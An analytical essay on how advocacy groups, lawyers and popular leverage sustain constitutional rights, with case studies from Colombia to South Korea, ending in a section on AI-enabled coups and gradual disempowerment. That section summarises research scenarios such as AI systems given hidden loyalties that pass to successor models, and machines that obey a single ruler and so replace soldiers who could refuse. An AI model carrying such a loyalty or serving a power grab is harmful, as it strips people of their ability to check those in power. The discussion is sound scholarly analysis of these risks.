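India had nearly all the conditions for a rights revolution except the support structure. After Indira Gandhi's emergency rule ended in 1977, leading justices greatly expanded the constitution's protection of equality and of the poor, and even accepted letters from citizens as petitions. But Indian lawyers mostly practiced alone, without a firm's specialization or spare income, and the country had few foundations or advocacy groups to pay for cases. Epp blames this weakness for the failure of the revolution the judges tried to start.

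He uses Canada to test the effect of a new bill of rights, because it adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, in the middle of the period he studies. He finds that rights cases were already taking up more of the Supreme Court's time before then. Canadian governments had by that time expanded legal aid, and the court had gained control over which cases it heard in 1975. Britain had no bill of rights and a conservative judiciary, but rights cases still gained ground there. Its advocacy groups could use ordinary law, as the Child Poverty Action Group did when its litigation overturned some of the sex discrimination in a 1975 social security act.

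Four countries are too few to rule out rival explanations, particularly since they also differ in wealth and in how their courts choose cases. Causation could also run the other way, because donors are more willing to fund lawsuits once judges seem open to ruling for plaintiffs. Epp answers that the groups, lawyers and money came before the surge in cases. This timing is his best evidence, though he acknowledges that encouragement from judges also led people to invest in litigation.

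Epp mainly measures what courts pay attention to, but officials may ignore a right that a court declares. He argues that a support structure also helps with enforcement, since a ruling changes little unless somebody knows about it and can threaten to sue again.

### Suing without a lawyer

Epp assumes that lawsuits are slow, expensive and technical, but Costa Rica and Colombia changed their laws so that constitutional claims are not.

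Costa Rica created a constitutional chamber of its Supreme Court in 1989. Anyone can file a claim there at any hour, without a lawyer, a fee or special wording. Claims rose from roughly 2,000 in 1990 to more than 13,000 in 2002, in a country of about four million people. The constitution had existed since 1949, and there had been no large increase in advocacy groups or litigation funding beforehand. The political scientist Bruce Wilson attributes the growth mainly to the new rules of access.

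In 1997 the chamber ordered the public health insurer to supply antiretroviral drugs to patients with AIDS, five years after rejecting a similar claim. The insurer soon extended the treatment to others. But the people who sue are not always those in greatest need. Wilson and the physician Ole Norheim examined a small sample of successful suits for medicines from 2008 and judged that more than 70 percent concerned low-priority or experimental treatments. Gutmann and colleagues' compliance database does not cover health care, so it includes none of these cases.

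Colombia's 1991 constitution created the tutela, a claim that anyone can bring before almost any judge to protect a fundamental right. The judge must decide within ten days and can order the arrest of an official who disobeys. Colombians filed about 10,000 tutelas in 1992, 344,000 in 2008 and 620,000 in 2019, when there was about one for every 80 people. About two-fifths of those filed in 2008 concerned health care, and many demanded treatment that insurers already had a duty to provide.

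A tutela normally settles only one person's claim, so patients with the same problem had to sue one after another. In 2008 the Constitutional Court combined 22 health cases and ordered the government to repair the health system. Among other things, the government had to give poorer Colombians the same benefits as people in formal jobs, whose plan covered far more. It finished merging the two benefit packages in 2012. The court could see from the repeated individual suits that the failure was general, whereas showing a general failure in Chicago had taken a study by the ACLU.

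These countries are counterexamples to the strict version of Epp's claim, that courts take up rights only where advocates, lawyers and money are already in place. People need that help less when the state makes suing nearly free, and anything else that makes suing cheaper, possibly including AI, might have a similar effect. Easy filing is probably not enough without enough judges to hear the cases. India's Supreme Court accepted letters as petitions, but it was a single overloaded court, whereas Colombia could use thousands of local judges.

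The tutela also works best against an official who owes something and is slow to provide it. Between 2002 and 2008, while Colombians were filing hundreds of thousands of tutelas, soldiers killed at least 6,402 civilians and passed them off as guerrillas who had died in combat, according to the tribunal that investigates crimes from the country's armed conflict. The tutela's ten-day procedure could do little for people who were already dead or whom the army denied having encountered. Mothers from the town of Soacha, near Bogotá, formed a group to press for prosecutions.

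### From a clause to a clinic in South Africa

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care and requires the state to take reasonable measures toward it within its available resources. Thiagraj Soobramoney, a man with kidney failure, sued under the constitution in 1997 for dialysis at a public hospital. The Constitutional Court accepted that the hospital had too few machines and ruled against him. He died soon afterward.

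Zackie Achmat and other activists founded the Treatment Action Campaign in December 1998. It taught patients the science of HIV, organized marches, won the support of trade unions and raised money abroad. About 70,000 babies a year were contracting HIV from their mothers, and one of the campaign's demands was the drug nevirapine. A single dose for a mother in labor and another for her newborn cut transmission by nearly half. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, but the government allowed it at only two public pilot sites in each province, citing doubts about safety and the cost of the counseling that went with it.

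The campaign sued in August 2001, with lawyers from the Legal Resources Centre, a public interest law firm. Doctors in public hospitals testified that they could give the drug safely if the government let them. The High Court ruled for the campaign that December. In July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift the restriction without delay and to extend testing and counseling.

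Some provinces began expanding their programs before the final judgment, and others delayed even after it. In Mpumalanga, clinics outside the pilot sites still lacked the drug months later, and the province acted only after the campaign began contempt proceedings. A 2010 national survey found that 3.5 percent of babies whose mothers had HIV were infected at four to eight weeks, compared with around a fifth expected without treatment. The lawsuit was not the only cause of the fall, because South Africa had better drugs by then and a health minister who had resisted treatment lost her post in 2008.

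The campaign's case differed from Soobramoney's in more than organization. He asked for an expensive treatment that the hospital was already rationing, while the campaign asked permission to use a free one. It is easier to compare what happened after court victories. In 2000 Irene Grootboom and several hundred of her neighbors, who were living on a sports field, won a ruling that the state's housing policy was unreasonable. No group comparable to the Treatment Action Campaign pursued the government afterward, and Grootboom died in 2008 still living in a shack.

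### Breaking the supporters, then the court

The Egyptian government destroyed support for the Supreme Constitutional Court before it took control of the court, according to Tamir Moustafa's *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007). President Sadat set up the court in 1979 to reassure foreign investors, who remembered how Nasser had seized private companies. The justices had a say in choosing new members, and by custom the president promoted the most senior of them to chief justice.

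Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court protected property as the regime intended, but opposition parties and human rights lawyers also learned to use it. Its rulings against the electoral laws led to the dissolution of parliament in 1987 and again in 1990. The court was also careful, upholding the special security courts that the regime used against its most dangerous opponents. That may be why the regime tolerated its other decisions for so long.

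From the mid-1990s the Egyptian government acted against the people who brought the cases. Court-appointed administrators took over the lawyers' professional association. In 1998 the authorities detained the head of the Egyptian Organization for Human Rights over a foreign grant. A 1999 law tightened state control of private associations. The Supreme Constitutional Court struck it down in June 2000, and within weeks police arrested Saad Eddin Ibrahim, a sociologist whose center was preparing to monitor that year's elections. In July the court ruled that judges had to supervise the voting.

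In 2001 Mubarak appointed Fathi Naguib, who had helped the government draft restrictive laws, as chief justice of Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court. By custom the president promoted the court's senior justice, but no written rule stopped him from choosing an outsider. Naguib quickly added new justices, and the court became far less troublesome to the government. A new law on associations followed in 2002.

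In Moustafa's account, the groups that supported the court needed it to hear them, and it needed them to bring cases and raise an alarm if the president attacked it. The order of events fits this account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Mubarak moved against the court because its election ruling had hurt his interests. Either way, few organizations could still protest.

### Civil society across countries

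Moustafa and Epp chose countries where something notable happened. In *Civil society and compliance with constitutions* (2023), the economists Jacek Lewkowicz and Anna Lewczuk looked for a general pattern in data on many countries over time. They found that governments keep their constitutional promises better where civil society, the sphere of voluntary organizations outside the state, is stronger. Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues cite the study in their list of consequences a government may face for breaking its constitution, which also includes dismissal and defeat at the polls.

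This kind of association cannot show that the organizations caused the compliance. A government that respects its constitution doesn't jail activists, so compliance also strengthens civil society. As with democracy, part of the link may also be built into the compliance scores. Older influences could explain both. Other research that Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues review links compliance today to a country's historical experience with representative assemblies and to its culture, either of which might also make people more willing to join organizations. A measure of civil society as a whole also combines groups that sue the government with groups that never would.

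A sudden change in funding would be a better test if its cause lay outside the country. The United States canceled most of its foreign aid programs in 2025, and advocacy groups in many countries lost money for reasons that had little to do with their own governments. Researchers could compare compliance in countries whose groups relied heavily on that money with compliance elsewhere, though they would also have to account for the loss of American diplomatic pressure.

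### Executive orders against American law firms

Large American law firms belong to the support structure because they take rights cases without charge, paid for by their corporate work. In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several of them, citing cases they had worked on and lawyers they had hired, some of whom had investigated him. The orders suspended security clearances, restricted access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they used the firms, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*. Several firms told the courts that the orders would in effect bankrupt them.

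Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's orders against them, and four district judges blocked the orders as unconstitutional. At least nine other firms settled, promising free legal work for causes the White House supported. The White House valued that work at nearly $1 billion in total. WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders* reports that prominent lawyers left several of those firms in protest. Paul Weiss pledged $40 million worth of work, and the White House withdrew an order against it. *Karoline Leavitt's Words Come Back to Bite Trump in Legal Fight*, from The New Republic, a magazine hostile to Trump, adds that firms gave up diversity programs and much of their work in areas such as immigration.

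The firms faced a coordination problem like the one in Weingast's game. If every firm had refused to settle, clients would have had nowhere safer to go. A firm that fought alone risked losing clients to a rival that had settled, and partners can take their clients with them when they leave. The four firms that fought won in court, but other people's rights could still suffer despite the rulings. If a firm quietly declines an immigrant's case, the immigrant may never learn why, and a judge can't review the refusal if nobody reports it.

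In March 2026 the Justice Department said it would drop its appeals in the law firm executive order cases, then changed its mind a day later without explanation. At the hearing in May, its lawyer argued that judges could not review the president's decisions on security clearances. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could then revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could stop it and said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. The appeals court had still not ruled by November 19, when the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said the dispute could go on to the Supreme Court, particularly if the judges were divided (Simson 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

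The American Bar Association, the largest lawyers' organization in the country, has been suing the administration since June 2025 over what it says is a general policy of intimidating lawyers, which individual firms' suits over individual orders do not address. Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed firms that had settled, demanding their communications about the deals and testimony from their leaders. The subpoenas may have been a litigation tactic rather than a new punishment, but settling had not kept those firms out of the dispute. The department also asked the judge to disqualify the association's counsel, Susman Godfrey, a request the association called another "effort to intimidate" the profession (Berg, 2026, *ABA Says Feds' Susman Godfrey DQ Bid Is More Intimidation*).

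In November, Judge Amir Ali ordered the White House to hand over its records on the orders and the settlements, including drafts and internal memos. He wrote that the drafts could "shed light on the government's motivation."

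## What happens when a government attacks the organizations themselves?

American law firms could at least keep practicing while they fought the president in court. Other governments have banned organizations that opposed them, cut off their money or jailed their leaders. An organization can defend a right only while it survives, so Chilton and Versteeg's theory depends on what happens in these cases.

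Their 2020 book has case studies of Poland, Tunisia, Myanmar, Colombia and Russia. They chose countries where rights had recently changed or come under stress, according to UVA Today, and interviewed judges, lawmakers and activists there. The Poland and Colombia studies cover individual rights, while the other three cover the rights of unions in Tunisia, political parties in Myanmar and religious groups in Russia. Chilton and Versteeg concluded that organizations in all three of those countries had used the constitution to protect themselves.

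### Tunisia's unions

The Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT) has about a million members in a country of 12 million. In 2013 and 2014 it led talks that ended a dangerous deadlock between political parties, for which it shared the Nobel Peace Prize. It also helped draft the 2014 constitution, according to *Between Resistance and Fragmentation*. The book's chapter *Right to Unionize* describes how Tunisian unions then used that constitution to protect their rights.

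In July 2021 President Kais Saied shut down parliament. The UGTT supported him at first and opposed him only as he took more power, according to Africanews' *Tunisia's powerful UGTT union calls nationwide strike for January 21* (2025). This is how group B behaves in Weingast's game when the ruler robs only group A. Nawaat, a Tunisian news site, describes Saied as taking on parties, unions and civic groups separately rather than fighting all his opponents at once.

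Saied's 2022 constitution kept the rights to unionize and strike but removed most of the checks on the president. That June, the UGTT held a national strike of public employees. Before the strike, Ford's *Tunisian labor confederation challenges president* (2022) called it the biggest challenge to Saied since he took full control. He went ahead with the new constitution anyway.

The government moved against the union itself in August 2025, though without banning it. Saied defended supporters who had tried to attack the UGTT's headquarters. The prime minister then ordered public employees on loan to unions back to their ordinary jobs, according to allAfrica's *Prime Minister Ends Practice of Placing Employees At Disposal of Trade Unions* (2025). The government also stopped deducting union dues from members' pay, according to Nawaat. Without payroll deduction, a union loses the dues of members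 who don't get around to paying. The draft budget for 2026 also moved from negotiated wages toward wages set by the state, according to The New Arab's *Tunisia's powerful UGTT union faces existential battle*.

The UGTT called a general strike for January 21, 2026. Its leader, Noureddine Taboubi, said, "We do not fear jail," but he resigned on December 23 amid infighting and returned only a week before the strike date. The strike apparently did not take place, since in February Stratfor's *In Tunisia, UGTT Infighting Risks Playing Into President Saied's Hands* (2026) referred to "any rescheduled national strike."

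Part of the quarrel concerned a 2021 congress's decision to let the union's leaders serve unlimited terms. In March 2026 a new congress, held a year early, restored the two-term limit, though some delegates denounced the meeting as a coup, according to allAfrica's *Entre réformes et contestations* (2026). The political scientist Mohamed Dhia Hammami thinks the union's internal problems and shortage of money make it hard to take political positions (reported in Benin Web TV's *Slaheddine Selmi élu à la tête de l'UGTT* (2026)). In September the new leadership was still planning a general strike and demanding the release of jailed unionists, according to Marzouk's *Ugtt : grève générale maintenue, libération des syndicalistes exigée* (2026).

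Smaller strikes have achieved more. Fuel truck drivers stopped work for 48 hours in September 2026 over an agreement that had gone unapplied since 2019, then announced a three-day strike for November. On November 17, employers agreed to a special bonus, and the authorities began arranging the drivers' social security coverage. The union called off the strike, according to allAfrica's *La grève du transport des hydrocarbures* (2026). The UGTT can still win benefits for workers who can cut off the country's fuel supply, but it has not been able to keep Saied from jailing its members.

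### Myanmar's parties

Myanmar's 2008 constitution, which the generals wrote, allowed political parties. Dozens of new ones appeared and used the constitution to protect their interests, according to *Right to Form Political Parties*, another chapter of the book. The largest party, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD), had existed since 1988 and won 396 of the 476 seats contested in November 2020.

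On February 1, 2021, Myanmar's army arrested the leaders of the National League for Democracy and took power, citing the constitution's emergency clause. Hundreds of thousands of public employees, including doctors, teachers and railway workers, refused to work for the new regime. The army shot protesters and jailed strikers. Some soldiers deserted, but the army did not split, and it kept much of the country's income from gas exports.

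In January 2023 the junta gave parties 60 days to register again under a new law. The NLD refused, and in March the election commission dissolved it along with 39 other parties. The military's own party won the elections that began in December 2025.

The constitution had left room for this. It lets citizens form organizations only "if not contrary to the laws" on security, order and morality, in a section quoted by ICNL, a group that tracks laws on associations. Another section takes away a party's right to exist if it receives foreign help or has contact with armed rebels. In 2021 the ousted lawmakers declared the constitution void and published a charter of their own.

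A party can survive a ban. The NLD had also lost its legal status in 2010 for refusing to register, but two years later it won nearly all the seats it contested in by-elections. David, Myat and Holliday's *Liberalism and illiberalism in Myanmar's National League for Democracy* (2023) describes the party's years in government, from 2016 to 2021, as an interlude between two periods as the main opposition.

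### Russia's banned denominations

Chilton and Versteeg conclude in *Freedom of Religion* that Russian religious groups used the constitution to soften the worst effects of proposed violations. The chapter also distinguishes majority from minority religions, and the case of the Jehovah's Witnesses shows how important that distinction is.

The Witnesses registered with the Russian government in 1992 and again in 1998, after Russia passed a restrictive law on religion. The Constitutional Court defended freedom of conscience each time someone challenged that law, according to Thomas's *Russian Federation Constitutional Court Decisions on Russia's 1997 Law* (2003). But according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia*, a deputy prosecutor general wrote to prosecutors' offices across the country in January 2007, and prosecutors later brought cases under a separate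 law against extremism. In 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned the Witnesses' national center and all of their nearly 400 local organizations.

In June 2022, the European Court of Human Rights ruled six to one that Russia's 2017 ban on Jehovah's Witnesses was unlawful. It ordered Russia to end the prosecutions and pay about €63 million, mostly for seized property, according to HRWF's *Strasbourg rules Russia's ban on Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017 is unlawful* (2022). Russia, by then no longer a member of the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, refused to comply. Witnesses still meet, but secretly and at the risk of prison. Forum 18's *The right to believe, to worship and witness*, a series of reports on religious freedom, describes torture by officials who go unpunished, and believers who lost their Russian citizenship and were deported after serving their sentences. It also covers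 Muslims who meet to study the Turkish theologian Said Nursi.

The Witnesses had 24 years of legal existence under the 1993 constitution, so the right may have been one of Chilton and Versteeg's speed bumps. But the theory is hard to test because it allows for determined governments to win. An organization's survival supports the theory, while its destruction can be explained by saying the government was determined enough. For a useful test, researchers would have to specify beforehand how determined a government must be to win.

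### Hong Kong and Belarus

Hong Kong's Basic Law, which serves as the city's constitution, guarantees the right to form unions and to strike. The Hong Kong Confederation of Trade Unions had about 145,000 members when Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020. The law made collusion with foreign forces punishable by up to life in prison, and the confederation had long worked with unions abroad. By mid-2021 its chairwoman and general secretary were in jail on charges connected with the democracy movement.

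On July 31, 2021, the city's education department cut ties with the teachers' union, the confederation's largest member, after Chinese state media called it a "malignant tumor". Ten days later, the union announced that it would disband. In October, the confederation's delegates voted to close it after some members received threats. No court had ordered either organization to dissolve. Unions loyal to Beijing carried on as before, so anyone who only counted unions in Hong Kong would have missed most of the change.

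Belarus dissolved its independent unions through the courts. In August 2020 workers at large state enterprises, including the potash mines that earn much of the country's foreign currency, went on strike over a rigged presidential election. Police detained strike leaders and managers fired workers. In April 2022 the security services arrested the leaders of the independent union confederation, which had roughly 10,000 members. The Supreme Court dissolved the confederation that July.

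### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, when his opponents held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. For a few hours, he attacked nearly every organization that could resist him. A military decree banned political activity by parties and the Assembly, banned strikes and rallies, and put the media under military control.

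South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The rule was unusually clear and so easy to rally around, since everyone knew that 151 votes were needed and where the vote had to take place. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast an appeal for people to go to the Assembly, and thousands did. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get past the police. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in, while parliamentary staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at them. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from President Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. He lifted it about three and a half hours later.

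The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members, called a general strike that morning, to last until Yoon resigned. The Assembly had already voted to lift martial law, so the unions did not defeat it, but they helped organize the rallies that followed. The Assembly failed to impeach Yoon on December 7, when most of his party stayed away, but succeeded a week later.

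The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025 by eight votes to none. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to resistance by citizens and partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. Lee won the election that June. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his former defense minister to 30 years. Yoon appealed.

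### What went with survival

Six cases cannot establish why some organizations survived and others did not, particularly because the cases were chosen partly for their outcomes. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so many explanations would fit six cases equally well. The table also leaves out some of the safest organizations, such as the Russian Orthodox Church, because governments choose their targets.

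| Organization | Size or support | Could stop essential work | Police and soldiers obeyed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia's UGTT | About 8% of the population | Yes | Yes | Legal but weakened |
| Myanmar's NLD | 83% of contested seats | Its supporters tried | Mostly | Dissolved in 2023 |
| Jehovah's Witnesses in Russia | About 0.1% of the population | No | Yes | Banned in 2017, active in secret |
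| Hong Kong's union confederation | About 2% of the population | In part | Yes | Closed itself in 2021 |
| Belarus's independent unions | About 0.1% of the population | In part | Yes | Dissolved in 2022 |
| South Korea's opposition parties | 64% of Assembly seats | No | Only in part | Survived |

A large membership seems to protect an organization, but probably works best against a ruler who still wants to appear lawful. The UGTT's members make up more than 3.5 percent of the population, the share whose protests worry governments, and Saied has weakened the union without trying to abolish it. The NLD had far more support, but the army dissolved it anyway.

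Control of essential work has a similarly mixed record. It won the Tunisian drivers a bonus and social security, which cost Saied little. In Belarus and Myanmar, strikers demanded a much larger concession, that the rulers give up power, and the rulers could hold out longer than workers without wages. Myanmar's generals could also rely on gas from offshore fields, which need few workers.

An organization's money is vulnerable if the government handles it. Saied could hurt the UGTT without restricting its legal rights because the union's dues passed through the state payroll. The Russian government seized the Witnesses' property outright.

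Foreign ties helped organizations least where the government wanted nothing from those foreign partners. Russia could ignore the European Court, whereas Poland wanted the EU's money and Pinochet feared sanctions. The ties can also give a government an excuse to attack the organizations, as they did in Hong Kong.

An organization's age may also matter. Linos notes that in Chilton and Versteeg's Polish case, newly formed protest groups could not resist the government, and she thinks established organizations do better. But age did not protect the NLD or the Hong Kong confederation, which had each existed for about three decades.

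The clearest difference between South Korea and the other five cases is that some of the soldiers and police held back. A closer comparison is South Korea in May 1980, when the constitution also let the Assembly demand an end to martial law. Members were due to meet on May 20 to discuss it, but troops sealed the building, preventing the meeting. That same week, soldiers killed well over 100 people in Gwangju, and the new military rulers dissolved all the parties before the end of the year. In 2024, an army colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly. He later testified that he had told the troops following him not to cross the bridge that leads to it.

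## Would a holder of advanced AI still need people who can refuse?

Colonel Cho's refusal mattered because President Yoon could not empty the Assembly without soldiers. A president with machines that obeyed only him would not have needed the colonel. Since 2025 several researchers have argued that AI could free governments and companies from needing people's cooperation, and that this could weaken rights even without an attempted coup.

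Their argument concerns a holder of advanced AI, meaning a government or company that controls AI systems able to do most of the work it now needs people for. No such holder exists yet, so any claim about how one would behave is an inference from states and companies that have always needed people.

### How AI could end the dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. States and companies also depend on human labor and thought, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence has done more than voting to make states and economies serve people, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without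 it.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do both, with effects that no one needs to plan. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and states would automate to keep up with their rivals. As wages shrank, governments would draw more of their revenue from the profits of AI and would lose less by withdrawing civil liberties.

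Redistribution might not restore the balance. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people who lived on that income would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways someone could do this deliberately. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A company executive could plant a hidden loyalty in one model, which would pass it on to the models it helped build, eventually including systems used by an army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons, plan a takeover or break into other people's computers. After a coup, the new ruler could respond to a general strike by using AI to run the economy, and could discard the allies who had helped him. In Myerson's terms, he would not need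 captains, so he would have no reason to give them a court that could depose him.

Both arguments assume that rulers have respected rights largely because they needed people. If rulers respect rights mainly out of conviction or habit, AI would change much less.

### Four things people can withhold

Leverage is the harm a group can do to a power holder by withdrawing its work, money, votes or obedience. AI would have to do something different to weaken each form of leverage.

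| What people withhold | What happens to the power holder | What would weaken the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Output falls | AI that can do the strikers' jobs |
| Taxes | The government runs short of money | AI profits that the government can tax instead |
| Votes | Politicians lose office | A ruler who no longer needs others to accept the result |
| Obedience | Nobody carries out the order | AI that can guard, arrest, fight and administer |

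A government's dependence on its people's taxes could end early, because a few very profitable companies could replace the money. That would still be a large change, since corporate taxes supplied about 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and most of the rest came from people's wages and spending.

Votes are different because they could lose their power without a machine replacing voters. Kulveit and colleagues describe how elections could continue on schedule while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and how to write them. A vote also removes a president who wants to stay only if other people refuse to help him ignore the result, as Pinochet's junta refused.

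That makes obedience the most important of the four for constitutional rights. Kulveit and colleagues give two ways in which the need for it restrains a government. A government cannot treat people too badly if its soldiers and police are their sons and neighbors. Any unit or individual can also refuse a particular order.

### The arithmetic of a strike

Suppose an economy needs 100 units of labor and people supply all of them. If 30 percent of workers strike, the economy loses 30 units. If AI supplies 80 units and people supply 20, a strike by 30 percent of workers removes 6 units, and a strike by all of them removes 20.

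This assumes that AI's 80 units are just as useful without the people, which often would not be true. If the other 20 units are the repairs that keep the power on, losing 30 percent of those repairs also idles 30 percent of everything else.

| Who does the work | Loss if 30% strike | Loss if everyone strikes |
|---|---|---|
| People do all 100 units | 30 | 100 |
| AI does 80 and can carry on alone | 6 | 20 |
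| AI does 80 but is useless without the other 20 | 30 | 100 |

In the last row each worker has more leverage than before. When there were 100 workers, each could remove one unit of output. Now there are 20, and each can remove five. Oil workers in Iran had similar leverage when they went on strike against the Shah in the autumn of 1978. They were a tiny part of the workforce, but they cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million, in a state that depended on oil. Tunisia's fuel drivers got their bonus in the same way.

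However, an employer can need a job done without needing any particular person to do it. In the example, AI has displaced 80 workers, and if they can do the remaining jobs, the employer can quickly replace the strikers. This may be why wages in the simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment* rise at first, as AI takes over some tasks, and then collapse well before it has taken over all of them. Workers with skills that few others have would keep their leverage.

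A small group is also easier to buy off. The employer could pay 20 people five times as much each for the same total it used to pay 100. The group might accept and leave everyone else's rights undefended, much as teachers' unions put teachers first during the pandemic.

The reply also depends on AI stopping short of the last 20 units. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled at 80 units, the remaining workers could keep their position for decades, but otherwise they would have it for only a few years.

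### Oil revenue as a test

States funded by oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest historical comparison, because a government that sells oil needs less money from its citizens. Scholars disagree about whether oil makes governments less accountable.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that earlier studies compared countries over short periods, and so could not rule out that an oil-rich country had a dictator for reasons that predated the oil. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time and found no evidence that resource wealth held back democracy.

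Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that this was true only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when only countries producing at least $500 per person counted as oil producers. The result also held in Haber and Menaldo's own model once it allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980.

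Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the profits from oil. Foreign companies kept most of them until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Rulers then gained a large income that didn't come from their citizens. This supports the argument about dependence better than a simple link between oil and dictatorship would. It also shows that a political pattern can hold for a long time and then change within about a decade, so the long history of rulers needing people is weak evidence of what they would do if they stopped needing them.

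Some researchers think events particular to the Middle East and North Africa produced what looks like a worldwide effect. Eight of the 11 countries that already produced $500 worth of oil per person in 1970 are in that region. Comparing each country with itself over time removes lasting differences between regions, but not the effects of events in one region after 1980.

A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to 20 years after. Before the peak, the countries' scores on V-Dem's democracy index moved in line with the group average. Fifteen years after it, scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue began to fall within a year or so of the peak. Protests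 and electoral competition increased over the next six or seven years, while killings and torture by the state stayed the same for about a decade and then fell sharply.

That sequence fits the idea that people gain leverage first and better treatment later. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about causation, because something else could have happened around the peak years. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil. Michael Ross worked on both studies, so they are not independent. But his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence across the field that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

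Most of this research measures democracy. Two studies look directly at rights:

- DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that repression costs a government less when it doesn't rely on citizens for revenue. States that relied on oil violated personal integrity rights more often, whichever measure of oil they used.
- Cingranelli, Fajardo-Heyward and Filippov (2014), in *Principals, Agents and Human Rights*, find that reliance on taxes makes politicians more willing to protect rights. But they also argue that more revenue from any source helps a government pay its officials properly and hold them to account, so oil money could work in both directions.

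FORRT's *Principals, Agents and Human Rights*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists one check of the tax result. The check reproduced the result from the original 1,918 observations, so a calculation error is unlikely, but it didn't test the claim on new evidence.

These findings concern how governments behave, not what their constitutions promise. In Saudi Arabia, for example, oil may have helped keep the constitution weak without making it a sham. If governments stopped needing their citizens, the constitutions that became shams would be those that already promise a lot.

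Oil does not determine the outcome. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one since. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and autocrats ruled both. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to spend on the public. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion.

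Even the richest oil states have needed soldiers and officials. Their history therefore provides evidence about what happens when rulers stop needing taxes, but little evidence about what would happen if rulers stopped needing people to obey them.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from Chenoweth and Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win a territory's independence. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of people taking part, because a large and varied crowd has ties to the police and soldiers facing it. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

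This doesn't show how many campaigns succeeded because soldiers defected. Soldiers also abandon a government when they think it is about to fall, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. The data also leave out movements that fear or arrests stopped before they grew large enough to count. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, so governments were getting better at surviving mass protest before they had advanced AI.

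A government whose forces have few ties to the protesters can survive very large protests, as Bahrain's did in 2011. The government recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad, from countries such as Pakistan and Syria. By some estimates, more than 100,000 people marched that February, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. In March, Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to support the government, which cleared the main protest site. Chenoweth counts Bahrain's movement among the few that failed despite involving more than 3.5 percent of the population. Foreign recruits can still refuse an order, so such a movement would presumably fare worse against machines that never refuse.

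A single refusal often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the army attacked in June, and a court-martial sent him to prison for five years. But a refusal can still work by alerting others. Davidson and colleagues cite the night in October 1973 when President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey, and a third official carried out the order. The outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An AI system that processed the dismissal would have given the public no such warning.

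### How far AI is from replacing them

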